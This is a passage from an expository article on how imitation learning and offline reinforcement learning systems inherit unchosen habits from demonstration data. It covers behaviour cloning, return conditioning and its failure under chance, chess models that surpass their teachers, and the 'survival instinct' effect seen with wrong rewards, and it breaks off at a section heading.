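# Unchosen values that AI systems inherit from demonstration data

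## How a model copies recorded behaviour, and what "values" means here

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from records of someone else exercising it. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than defining what counts as doing it well, as with driving a car, folding a shirt or answering a question. The records usually come from people at work, who have deadlines, habits, employers and limits. A system that copies them closely can pick up preferences that no designer asked for, such as favouring speed over caution.

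The model learns from a demonstration dataset, which records situations and the action that someone took in each. For a car, the situation s might be a camera image plus the current speed, and the action a might be the movement of the steering wheel and pedals. The collector is any person, company or system whose actions, instructions or selection shaped the dataset, including the driver, the firm that hired the driver and the software that chose which trips to store. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The behaviour policy, μ(a|s), is the pattern of action that produced the data, and the trained system has its own policy, π(a|s).

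The behaviour policy rarely comes from one person. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* that it is often unknown, because a dataset may mix random trials, several tasks, unrelated sources and logs from training other systems. Suppose nine drivers always roll through a stop sign and a tenth always stops. When pooled, their trips look the same as those of ten drivers who each roll through it nine times in ten.

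### Copying

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn from such data. It treats imitation as prediction: given the recorded situation, guess the recorded action. The 2021 survey *Imitation Learning* writes the usual objective as a penalty to minimise over N recorded pairs:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Each term gets larger as the probability the model gave to the collector's action gets smaller. At a stop sign where 90% of recorded drivers roll through and 10% stop, a model that predicts those shares has an average penalty of about 0.33 (in natural logarithms). A model that stops 99% of the time has an average penalty of about 4.15. The 90/10 prediction gives the lowest possible average, because the average penalty equals a fixed amount, due to the variety in the data, plus a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when π equals μ.

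The formula has no term for the law, safety or the drivers' intentions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse the same objective and stress that their "expert" can be any policy, good or bad. They prove that, if the model can represent the expert, then with probability at least 1−δ the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the clone's runs and the expert's is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies the model could express. More data of the same kind therefore bring the clone closer to the collector's behaviour, including any bad habits. The same objective is used to train language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

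A deployed model can behave more extremely than the people it copied. If demonstrators chose an action 90% of the time, and engineers set the finished system to always take its most probable action, the system will choose that action every time.

Cloning is of little use for actions or situations that the data don't cover. The support of a dataset is the set of actions that occur in it often enough to be learned. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the actions with μ(a|s) > ε, for some small threshold ε. Whole situations can also be missing from the data, and in those a cloned policy "can make arbitrary mistakes" (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, 2021). These mistakes come from the model, so an observer can't infer the collector's preferences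 from them.

### Asking for a good outcome

Most datasets mix good work with bad, so engineers often use conditioning. They train the model on actions labelled with an outcome or quality, c. Each training example has the form "in situation s, on a run that ended in c, the collector did a". When they use the model, they set c to the value they want.

Bayes' theorem shows what comes out. With enough data the model learns the share of each action among the records that carry the label c, and that share is

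P(a|s,c) = μ(a|s) · P(c|s,a) / P(c|s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so it only rescales the total to one, and the rule reduces to

π(a|s,c) ∝ μ(a|s) · P(c|s,a)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this expression in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* for the case where c is the total reward of a run, and describe the result as a re-weighting of the recorded behaviour. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same expression for continuous rewards.

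To return to the stop sign example with invented numbers, suppose a trip with a rolling stop has a 0.999 probability of ending without a crash and a 0.6 probability of counting as fast. Suppose the same probabilities for a trip with a full stop are 0.9999 and 0.4.

| Outcome requested | P(c \| roll) | P(c \| stop) | Share that rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain cloning) | – | – | 90% |
| no crash | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 89.99% |
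| fast trip | 0.6 | 0.4 | 93% |
| crash | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 98.9% |

For "no crash", the calculation gives 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.8991 for rolling and 0.1 × 0.9999 = 0.09999 for stopping, so asking for safety lowers the probability of rolling only from 90% to 89.99%. The last row shows that the data do contain the fact that rolling is ten times as dangerous in this example. But nearly every trip ends safely whether the driver rolled or stopped, so a safe ending is very weak evidence of a full stop. Asking for a fast trip makes rolling slightly more likely.

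In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) strengthen the request by writing the improved policy as the same product with an exponent, μ(a|s) · P(c|s,a)^w, and let the user choose the weight w after training. They found that larger weights improved performance up to a point, beyond which the method diverged. In the stop-sign example, w would have to reach about 2,440 for the request "no crash" to reduce the share of drivers who roll through the sign to one in two.

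The rule adds no new actions, since an action with μ(a|s) = 0 keeps probability zero whatever the label. A real neural network follows this only approximately, because it gives some probability to actions that resemble the recorded ones. The rule also doesn't change behaviour that is unrelated to the outcome. If P(c|s,a) is the same for every action, the factor cancels and π equals μ.

Split the action into two parts, b for rolling or stopping and q for signalling or not, and suppose signalling has no bearing on trip time once b is settled. Then

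π(b,q|s,c) = π(b|s,c) · μ(q|s,b)

and the signalling habit of each group passes through at its recorded rate. It can also ride along with something else. If 40% of rolling drivers signal and 80% of stopping drivers do, a request for a fast trip lowers signalling from 44% to just under 43%, though nobody asked for anything about signals.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used conditioning to pre-train a robot policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. An extra input marked whether each action was better than a learned estimate predicted. Later rounds of training added the robot's own attempts and human corrections. The full method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures, though we can't credit conditioning alone for these gains. The estimate predicts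 how many steps remain until success, so asking for a good action is closer to asking for a "fast trip" than for "no crash". Where chance decides outcomes, a good label marks lucky actions as well as good ones, a weakness the next section discusses.

A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward, normally by trial and error. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) defines the offline version as learning only from a fixed dataset, without new trials. A designer has specified the reward, but the system's estimates of it are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the data. Most methods therefore keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, the one that produced the data, so the new policy can still inherit the collector's habits.

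How much comes back depends on a setting. In the framework of Han and colleagues the best policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α) · μ(a|s)^(λ/α)

where Q is the estimated future reward, α controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices and λ controls how tightly the data bind it. At λ = α this is again the behaviour policy times a factor for quality, the same shape as the conditioning rule. A very large λ lets the recorded proportions dominate. At λ = 0 the proportions drop out, and the data only mark which actions the policy may use, so it would no longer matter that nine drivers in ten rolled. Designers pick a constraint to keep the reward estimates trustworthy. In doing so they also fix how much of the collector's habits the system keeps, whether or not they think of it that way.

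### Where unchosen preferences get in

The most obvious entry point is the person acting. Drivers who want to get home roll through stop signs, and μ records it. (Tesla's driving software supplies a real case, treated later.)

Someone or something then selects which trips to keep. A firm might discard trips on which passengers complained of delay. If this filter keeps 90% of the rolling trips and 50% of the stopping trips, rolling trips make up 94% of what remains, although no driver drove any differently. The calculation uses the conditioning rule with "kept" in place of c, so filtering a dataset amounts to conditioning before training starts. The people who do it often think of it as cleaning the data.

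Labels select in the same way. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used robot demonstrations that mix success with pauses, retries and errors. For each of two tasks, they combined 100 standard recordings with 100 full of retries and conditioned the model on a positive or negative label. Their robots then stacked bowls successfully in 90.0% of trials and hung keys in 56.7%, compared with 56.7% and 33.3% for the best earlier method of this kind. The label comes from a model trained to judge whether one frame lies more than 30 frames after another in a normal recording. It represents progress in the task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently judged the quality of the actions. Pauses due to care or confusion would presumably both count against the operator, which hardly matters for stacking bowls but could matter in other work.

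The last way unchosen values enter is through what gets recorded in the first place. In an essay on learning human values, Steinhardt and Evans observe that internet companies hold long histories of individual users, but only of what those users do online. A log may show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia most evenings, but not the exam and later internship that were the purpose of the reading.

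Missing information within a single record causes similar harm. Suppose the drivers at the stop sign are careful and stop whenever a pedestrian is near, which happens on one trip in ten. If the log doesn't record pedestrians, a clone learns to stop at random on one trip in ten, which is dangerous because it will often fail to stop when a pedestrian is near.

### Value, quirk or lack of skill

An inherited value here is a consistent preference that a trained system acquired from its data and that nobody specified. The term does not imply that the machine has feelings or beliefs. A preference is consistent if the system's actions favour the same kind of result across different situations, even when the means change. A quirk differs from a value in that it is a regularity that reflects the collector's circumstances and serves no goal. Lack of skill differs from both, because the collector had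 a goal but failed to achieve it.

Drivers' preferences, sensor errors and lack of skill can all produce the same pattern in a dataset. For example, the logs of three fleets could each show rolling stops at 90% of stop signs. The first fleet pays its drivers per delivery, and they roll through to save time. In the second, the drivers stop properly, but the speed sensors on most of the cars never read below walking pace, so the logs record full stops as slow rolls. The third employs beginners who mean to stop but brake too late. A system trained to copy any of these logs will roll through 90% of stop signs.

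The three cases differ away from the stop sign. The first fleet's drivers probably also follow too closely and hurry through amber lights, and a system trained on them would do the same, but the habit of rolling might fade on a stretch where it saves no time. The remedies also differ. A new sensor would fix the second dataset but not the first, and driving lessons would help only the third.

### Why watching is not enough

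Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would settle which of these one is seeing. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward, or goal, behind behaviour. It models a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which represents how much the person wants each result. p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

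Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. The proof takes one line (let p output π whatever reward it receives), and they call it trivial, but it means that very different goals can explain the same behaviour. A driver who always rolls through stop signs might want nothing and roll by rote. The driver might instead want exactly to perform each action in the policy, and do so competently, or want the exact opposite and choose the worst available action every time. More generally, if (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), in which both the person's goals and the way they pursue them are reversed. Further observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy in every situation.

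Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of goal and planner. The three silly pairs are close to the shortest possible, because each needs little beyond the policy itself, and reversing both goal and planner adds almost nothing to the length. An explanation that people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify which biases a person has and how strong they are.

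This last step is the weakest. It rests on qualitative argument, Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture, and all such program lengths depend on the choice of programming language. But the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, and it shows that we cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite by simplicity alone.

In practice, researchers assume a model of how people act and use it to infer their goals, so the inference depends on the model being right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual assumptions, none of which describes real people: that they act optimally, that they act optimally except for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer, or that they keep their behaviour as random as their goals permit. Muni, Derman and colleagues, in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*,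 add that standard imitation methods assume that experts maximise average returns and ignore the past, while behavioural economics finds that people are sensitive to risk and guided by experience.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification of the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Offline reinforcement learning has a related weakness. In *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet re-implemented the leading methods and found that none did best on both expert data and poor data. They attribute this to how strongly each method assumes that the recorded behaviour was optimal.

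Steinhardt and Evans show that an observer can misjudge a person's values by being wrong about which actions were open to the person, what the person knew, or what long-term plan the actions served. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. In a simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of observations, a model based on the assumption that people act optimally apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never does.

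Goals that people pursue through long plans are the hardest to infer from their behaviour. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, a model based on the assumption that they enjoy dull work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the correct goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could score lower, and training for accuracy would then favour the first model.

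### What would help

Some of the missing information has to be assumed. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Steinhardt and Evans discuss one possible assumption, that choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial period show what a person wants better than quick choices do. A driving log contains almost no such considered choices.

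The rest can come from evidence other than more of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and call because his confidence suggests he will win. Seeing how she plays when she knows his hand would help to distinguish these explanations. So would examining her reasoning, since she would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is high, or estimate it from his manner and call when it is low. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that the observer must already know what the internal parts of that reasoning represent.

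A trained model is easier to examine than a poker player. An engineer can place it in thousands of constructed situations, including some where rolling saves no time, and can inspect its internals, with the same caution. The engineer can also repair the sensor, remove the recordings of drivers paid per delivery, train again and see whether the habit disappears. The amount of data is also informative because, by Foster and colleagues' result, errors from having too few examples shrink as recordings accumulate, while a regularity that the collector really had stays. The engineer can also learn a good deal by asking the collector how the pay, instructions and equipment worked.

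There may be no test that can settle whether a person's behaviour reflects their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in almost any situation one could invent, but it may still be false, because addiction predicts the same behaviour. This ambiguity matters less for a cloned driving system. If "prefers speed" and "repeats a habit" imply the same action on every road, an engineer who only needs to know what the car will do doesn't have to decide which is right, but anyone who hopes to learn from the logs what the drivers wanted does.

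## What asking for a good outcome changes in chess and gambling tasks

An observer watching drivers at a stop sign may be unable to tell a preference from a mistake. Chess removes much of that doubt, because nearly everyone who plays wants to win, and computer programs far stronger than any person can grade each move. In a simple gambling task, the researcher sets the odds, so it is clear which bet is better. Both settings therefore make it easier to test which flaws remain when engineers ask a system that imitates people for better behaviour than it was shown.

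### Copying players of a given strength

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess programs that predict the move a person will play instead of the best move. The team used behaviour cloning to train nine models, each on 12 million games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players. Each model covered one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s, and the mean rating on the site was about 1525 at the time. Unlike most chess programs, Maia does not search ahead through possible replies, because searching made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. It plays the move to which it gives the highest probability.

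The Maia models matched between 46% and 53% of the moves people made. Versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, matched 33–41% when the team weakened them by limiting how far they searched. Each Maia model was most accurate for players in or near its own rating band. The models also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. They had learned the errors typical of each level along with the good moves.

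Yet each Maia plays better than the people it copies. The team's explanation, in the Lichess post *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, is that the 1100 model resembles a committee of 1100-rated players more than any one of them. Mistakes peculiar to one player average out, but many typical human blunders remain.

### When the copy beats its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how far this effect could go. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the text of Lichess games from 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None was given the board or the players' ratings.

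Models of this kind usually pick a move at random, using the probabilities they predict. A setting called temperature, τ, changes those probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the model makes each move about as often as the recorded players did, and near τ = 0 it almost always makes the most likely move.

At a temperature of τ = 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model with a cut-off of 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature. The other two did not surpass theirs at τ = 1, which fits a result Zhang and colleagues prove for an idealised case. If all demonstrators face the same situations equally often, a model that imitates the pool perfectly scores exactly their average, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's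 score.

Low temperature works like a majority vote, and its effect depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose two hypothetical groups of players both find the best move in a position 40% of the time. The first group spreads its errors over six bad moves, playing each 10% of the time. The second group plays the same bad move the other 60% of the time.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered errors | Best move, one shared error |
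|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two groups are equally skilled, and plain clones of them would play equally well. Lowering the temperature makes the first clone always play this position correctly and the second always play it incorrectly.

Real games contain both patterns. When Zhang and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 0.001 in the model with a cut-off of 1000, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Some of the other 70% were surely fine moves, but the estimated chance of winning was still only about 40%, so many errors remained at the lower τ. Zhang and colleagues stress that the method removes errors and gives no evidence of novel solutions.

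The paper's hypothesis for the failure at 1500 is that random slips explain most of the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Nearly all 1500-rated players would then lack the knowledge needed to play at 2000, so a vote among them could not supply it. Consistent with this, moves became less varied as the cut-off rose, in positions common enough to measure. But three cut-offs are thin evidence, and networks of this size may be unable to play any better, since the two successful models also stopped near 1500.

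Later work counts against that alternative. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the same three models and a fourth of equal size, trained on games without a rating limit, then trained copies of each further on grandmasters' games. The copies of the fourth model played much better, so network size probably didn't limit the others.

### Shared errors and shared tastes

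To control the spread of errors directly, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a large set of facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew 20% of them and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but at τ = 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. An answer that only 20% of experts give can easily be the most common one if the other 80% disagree with one another.

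Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which breaks this mechanism. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. In the earlier position, 60% of players share a bad habit. If the 40% who know the right move are specialists who reach the position twice as often, they would supply 80 records for every 60 from the others, or 57% of the total, and the right move would become the most likely one. But if the people with the bad habit produce most of the data, the bad move will be the most likely one even when they are a minority.

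The vote also applies to matters of taste. If 55% of equally strong players attack in some type of position and 45% defend, a model that always makes the most likely move attacks every time. Neither group made a mistake, so the model's preference for attacking is an inherited value rather than an error, and it is stronger than the players' own preference.

Frisoni and colleagues argue that models trained on pooled games drift towards the majority style and suppress rare but effective moves. As a remedy, they trained ten copies of a model, each on one grandmaster's games, then combined the five strongest using a component that chooses which copies to rely on at each move. The combination beat both the individual copies and models trained on pooled games. This result supports keeping styles apart, but it doesn't by itself show that the pooled models had been suppressing good rare moves.

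Another option is to tell the model whose play to imitate. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how Maia-2, released in 2024, replaced the separate Maias with one model that takes players' skill into account. Because the model is conditioned on a rating, asking for stronger play doesn't change habits that are equally common at every level.

### Asking for a high score

A more ambitious request is for a particular result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned offline reinforcement learning into a prediction task of this kind. For each step t of a recorded run, they computed the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

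R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the return-to-go, the situation and the recent history. To use the model, someone enters the total reward they want. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from that target, and the model predicts its next action with the updated target.

The method was simple but worked well. A model trained on random walks through a network of points could produce shortest paths that no expert had shown it. On nine datasets of simulated robot movement, where 100 is an expert's score, the method averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain cloning and 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading method for offline reinforcement learning.

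Chen and colleagues also asked whether their model was just imitating the best part of the data. They trained clones on only the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, and the best of these clones did about as well as the model in most tasks. The transformer itself seems to matter little, since a much smaller and simpler network given the same target matches it on most of these movement tasks, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

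In these tasks, the same actions nearly always lead to the same result, which makes the method look better than it is. If a run scored well, repeating its actions will score well again, but this stops being true once chance plays a part.

### Mistaking luck for merit

Suppose a dataset records people choosing between two bets, with half choosing each. The safe bet always pays 1. The risky bet pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1, so on average it pays 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. The conditioning rule then gives the following.

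| Outcome requested | Share taking the risky bet | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain cloning) | 50% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 100% | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| −1 | 100% | −0.4 |

Only the risky bet ever pays 5, so everyone in the data who won 5 had taken it. A system asked for the best possible result copies those winners and takes the worse bet every time, just as it would if asked for the worst result. It does worse than a system that copies everybody.

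Even if the demonstrators were so cautious that only one in a hundred took the risky bet, a model asked for a payoff of 5, the highest recorded, would still take it every time. Picking the most likely action instead would avoid this rare mistake.

In this example, asking for 1 works only because the risky bet never pays exactly 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task in which the risky bet can also pay 1. One action always pays 1. The gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. When the data contain both actions equally often, a third of the runs that paid 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17 instead of 1.

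Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in trained models. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, a Decision Transformer won about 57% of games at best, compared with 70% for CQL. Raising the amount of data from 5% to 100% of five million steps made no difference. They also tried Connect Four, with data that included a player who always dropped pieces in the rightmost column and an opponent who sometimes failed to block it. Such a strategy wins when the opponent slips, and the winning records look like good play. (The paper gives two figures for the Decision Transformer's best average score there, 0.8 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 means winning every game.)

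### When the request works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when conditioning on a return is safe. The requested total must occur often enough in the data from every starting point, actions must almost fully determine what happens, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the gap between the requested return and the average one the policy achieves is then at most

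ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest probability that chance disturbs a step, α is the lowest probability of the requested total in the recorded runs and H is the number of steps. In the betting example ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, since half the people take the risky bet and a tenth of those win. With one step the bound comes to 2.2. After rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1, so the bound promises nothing.

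Even a sensible request can leave much of a bad habit in place. One example has two actions and two possible results, winning and losing. With ε set to 0.1, the good action wins 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, while the bad action wins 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Each action therefore accounts for a win in 9% of all records, so a model asked to win picks each action half the time and wins half the time. The demonstrators won only 18% of the time, but the model still falls far short of the 90% it would win by always choosing the good action, and no other target would do better.

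Even without chance, the method can still fail because it learns from totals for whole runs. Suppose some drivers are fast up to a bridge and slow after it, while others do the reverse. No recorded trip is fast throughout, so the method has nothing to imitate when asked for a very short trip, although the data show how to drive both halves well. Combining such pieces is called stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers newer variants designed to address it.

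Return conditioning can still be a good choice when data are scarce and the demonstrators are competent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that it did well with only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, while one of the usual reinforcement learning methods was unstable.

### Repairing the label

Paster and colleagues proposed a fix, ESPER, that changes the return labels used to train the model. A neural network first sorts recorded runs into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help predict the demonstrator's actions and penalises any that help predict how chance events turn out. ESPER then labels every run with the average return of its group. In the betting example, the safe bets would ideally form one group labelled 1, and the risky bets, including the few that won 5, would form another labelled −0.4. Asking for a return of 1 then means asking the model to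 act like demonstrators who average 1.

ESPER scored the full 1.0 in the gambling task, where the Decision Transformer averaged about zero, and won 81% of games of 2048. But it needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the training settings and how the runs are grouped. CQL doesn't group runs, but it also scored 1.0 in the gambling task because it estimates the average future reward of each action and so isn't misled by a single lucky run.

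Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, showed that the problem comes more from the choice of label than from conditioning itself. If each run either succeeds or fails, and success is what the designer wants, then exact conditioning on success can't lower the success rate, even when outcomes depend partly on chance. The label "Won 5" doesn't meet these conditions because the goal was a high average payoff.

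Russo also describes how to build a label that does match an average. The engineer rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then marks each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. For the two bets, −1 becomes 0, 1 becomes 1/3 and 5 becomes 1. The safe bet then succeeds a third of the time and the risky one a tenth of the time. Conditioning on success raises the share of safe bets from 50% to 77% and the average payoff from 0.3 to 0.68. If the engineer collects fresh data with the new policy and repeats the procedure, the share rises to 92%.

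Such steps are safe but can be slow, which helps explain why people ask for exceptional results instead. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the rest averaged 0.5 and varied widely. The method found the reliable option much faster when only fairly high rewards counted as successes than when it used the faithful label. When the threshold for success was too high, the method favoured the volatile options and performed worse than the original data.

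The same analysis predicts how much of the demonstrators' behaviour a request will leave untouched. In any situation, the relative gain from the change in behaviour there equals

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

with each action weighted by how often the demonstrators took it. For the two bets this is 29%. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the demonstrators chose them equally often, it is 0.01%, and conditioning moves the split only from 50/50 to 49.5/50.5. Russo describes this as excessive caution. The request for "no crash" at the stop sign changed so little for the same reason.

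The gain also equals the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. An engineer can estimate it without new trials by comparing the two models on situations already in the data. If the two barely differ, asking for success has left the system doing what its demonstrators did. Russo's identities hold for exact conditioning, and he leaves open how well the comparison works for large models trained on limited data.

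## Simulated control data that outweighs the stated reward

An offline reinforcement learning system maximises a numerical reward that someone wrote down, which seems to give the designer more control than conditioning does. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested how much that reward matters by replacing it. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the exact reverse of the true one. On some datasets, these agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward, and occasionally better.

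### Where the data came from

Many of the experiments used D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same data. Its best-known part records three simulated robots. The hopper has one leg, walker2d has two, and halfcheetah is a two-legged runner whose runs never end early. The collectors here are computer programs. Fu and colleagues trained a policy by ordinary trial and error and recorded behaviour at several levels of skill:

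- The random sets come from a policy with no training at all.
- The medium sets hold a million steps from a policy whose training stopped partway.
- The medium-replay sets hold everything the learner did on its way to the medium level, including its early failures.
- The expert sets come from a fully trained policy, and the medium-expert sets mix expert and weaker data in equal parts.

The data in other parts of D4RL came from different sources. People supplied 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks with a simulated hand, and further demonstrations for a robot arm in a kitchen. A route planner produced the maze data by navigating to one random goal after another, and hand-written controllers that emulate human drivers produced the driving data. Scores range from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert.

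Except for the random policy, every policy used to collect the robot datasets had learned from the true reward. Deleting that reward from the records therefore does not remove its influence on the recorded behaviour.

### Scores with the wrong reward

At each step, the hopper's true reward is one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A run ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores for the recorded runs, for a policy trained only to imitate them, and for ATAC, one of the five algorithms that Li and colleagues tried.

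| Dataset | Recorded runs | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
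| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The strangest result is in the first row, where agents hopped forward for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000 even though the reversed reward they were trained on penalises staying up and moving forward. Imitation can't explain this, since the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average and the clone's runs lasted about 540.

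The policy that collected the data didn't have to be competent. In the hopper's random dataset, runs lasted an average of 22 steps before the hopper fell. Trained on that data, ATAC kept the hopper upright for 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the reversed reward.

### Why leaving the data looks worse than any reward

An offline system's reward estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in its data, so maximising estimated reward can lead it to choose an action it overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central danger of the offline setting.

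The usual defence is pessimism, or assuming the worst where the data are thin. One method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action recorded n times, so an action with 100 records is penalised a tenth as much as an action with one. Most methods stay close to the behaviour policy, which serves the same purpose. ATAC trains against an adversary that searches for unfavourable value estimates consistent with the data.

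Pessimism also lowers the estimated value of a recorded action that leads to a situation from which no recording continues, because the action's estimate includes the low estimate for what follows. The system therefore comes to favour paths along which the data continue. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though it results from how the estimates are calculated and requires no drive to survive.

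The effect can be large enough to outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1 and each later step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Staying within the data forever then gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Under the settings used in the ATAC runs, the estimated total for leaving the data could fall to −200, so the agent can prefer endless penalties to actions the data doesn't cover.

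The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so the data shows nothing after a fall, while steady hopping is followed by more hopping. In the medium set, a run's score is almost proportional to its length. Someone decided that a fall should end the run, and that decision partly acts as a reward for staying upright.

Li and colleagues strengthened this effect by deleting the final step of every fall before training on wrong rewards. If those steps had remained, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. The deletion made little difference to ATAC under the true reward (88.1 on the hopper's medium set, compared with 84.8).

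They made a similar choice with Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. A long run in these tasks normally means failure, because a good policy finishes quickly. The team ended each run on success and treated the arm as able to stay in the finished state forever, so successful runs counted as the longest. On the peg-insertion task, the clone succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones. If every run had lasted 500 steps, as in the original version, the data would generally not have had this bias.

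A policy that hops forward produced the medium dataset, so the long recordings in it show a robot hopping forward. An agent that stays within the behavior in those recordings can do little except hop forward too.

### Positive data bias, defined

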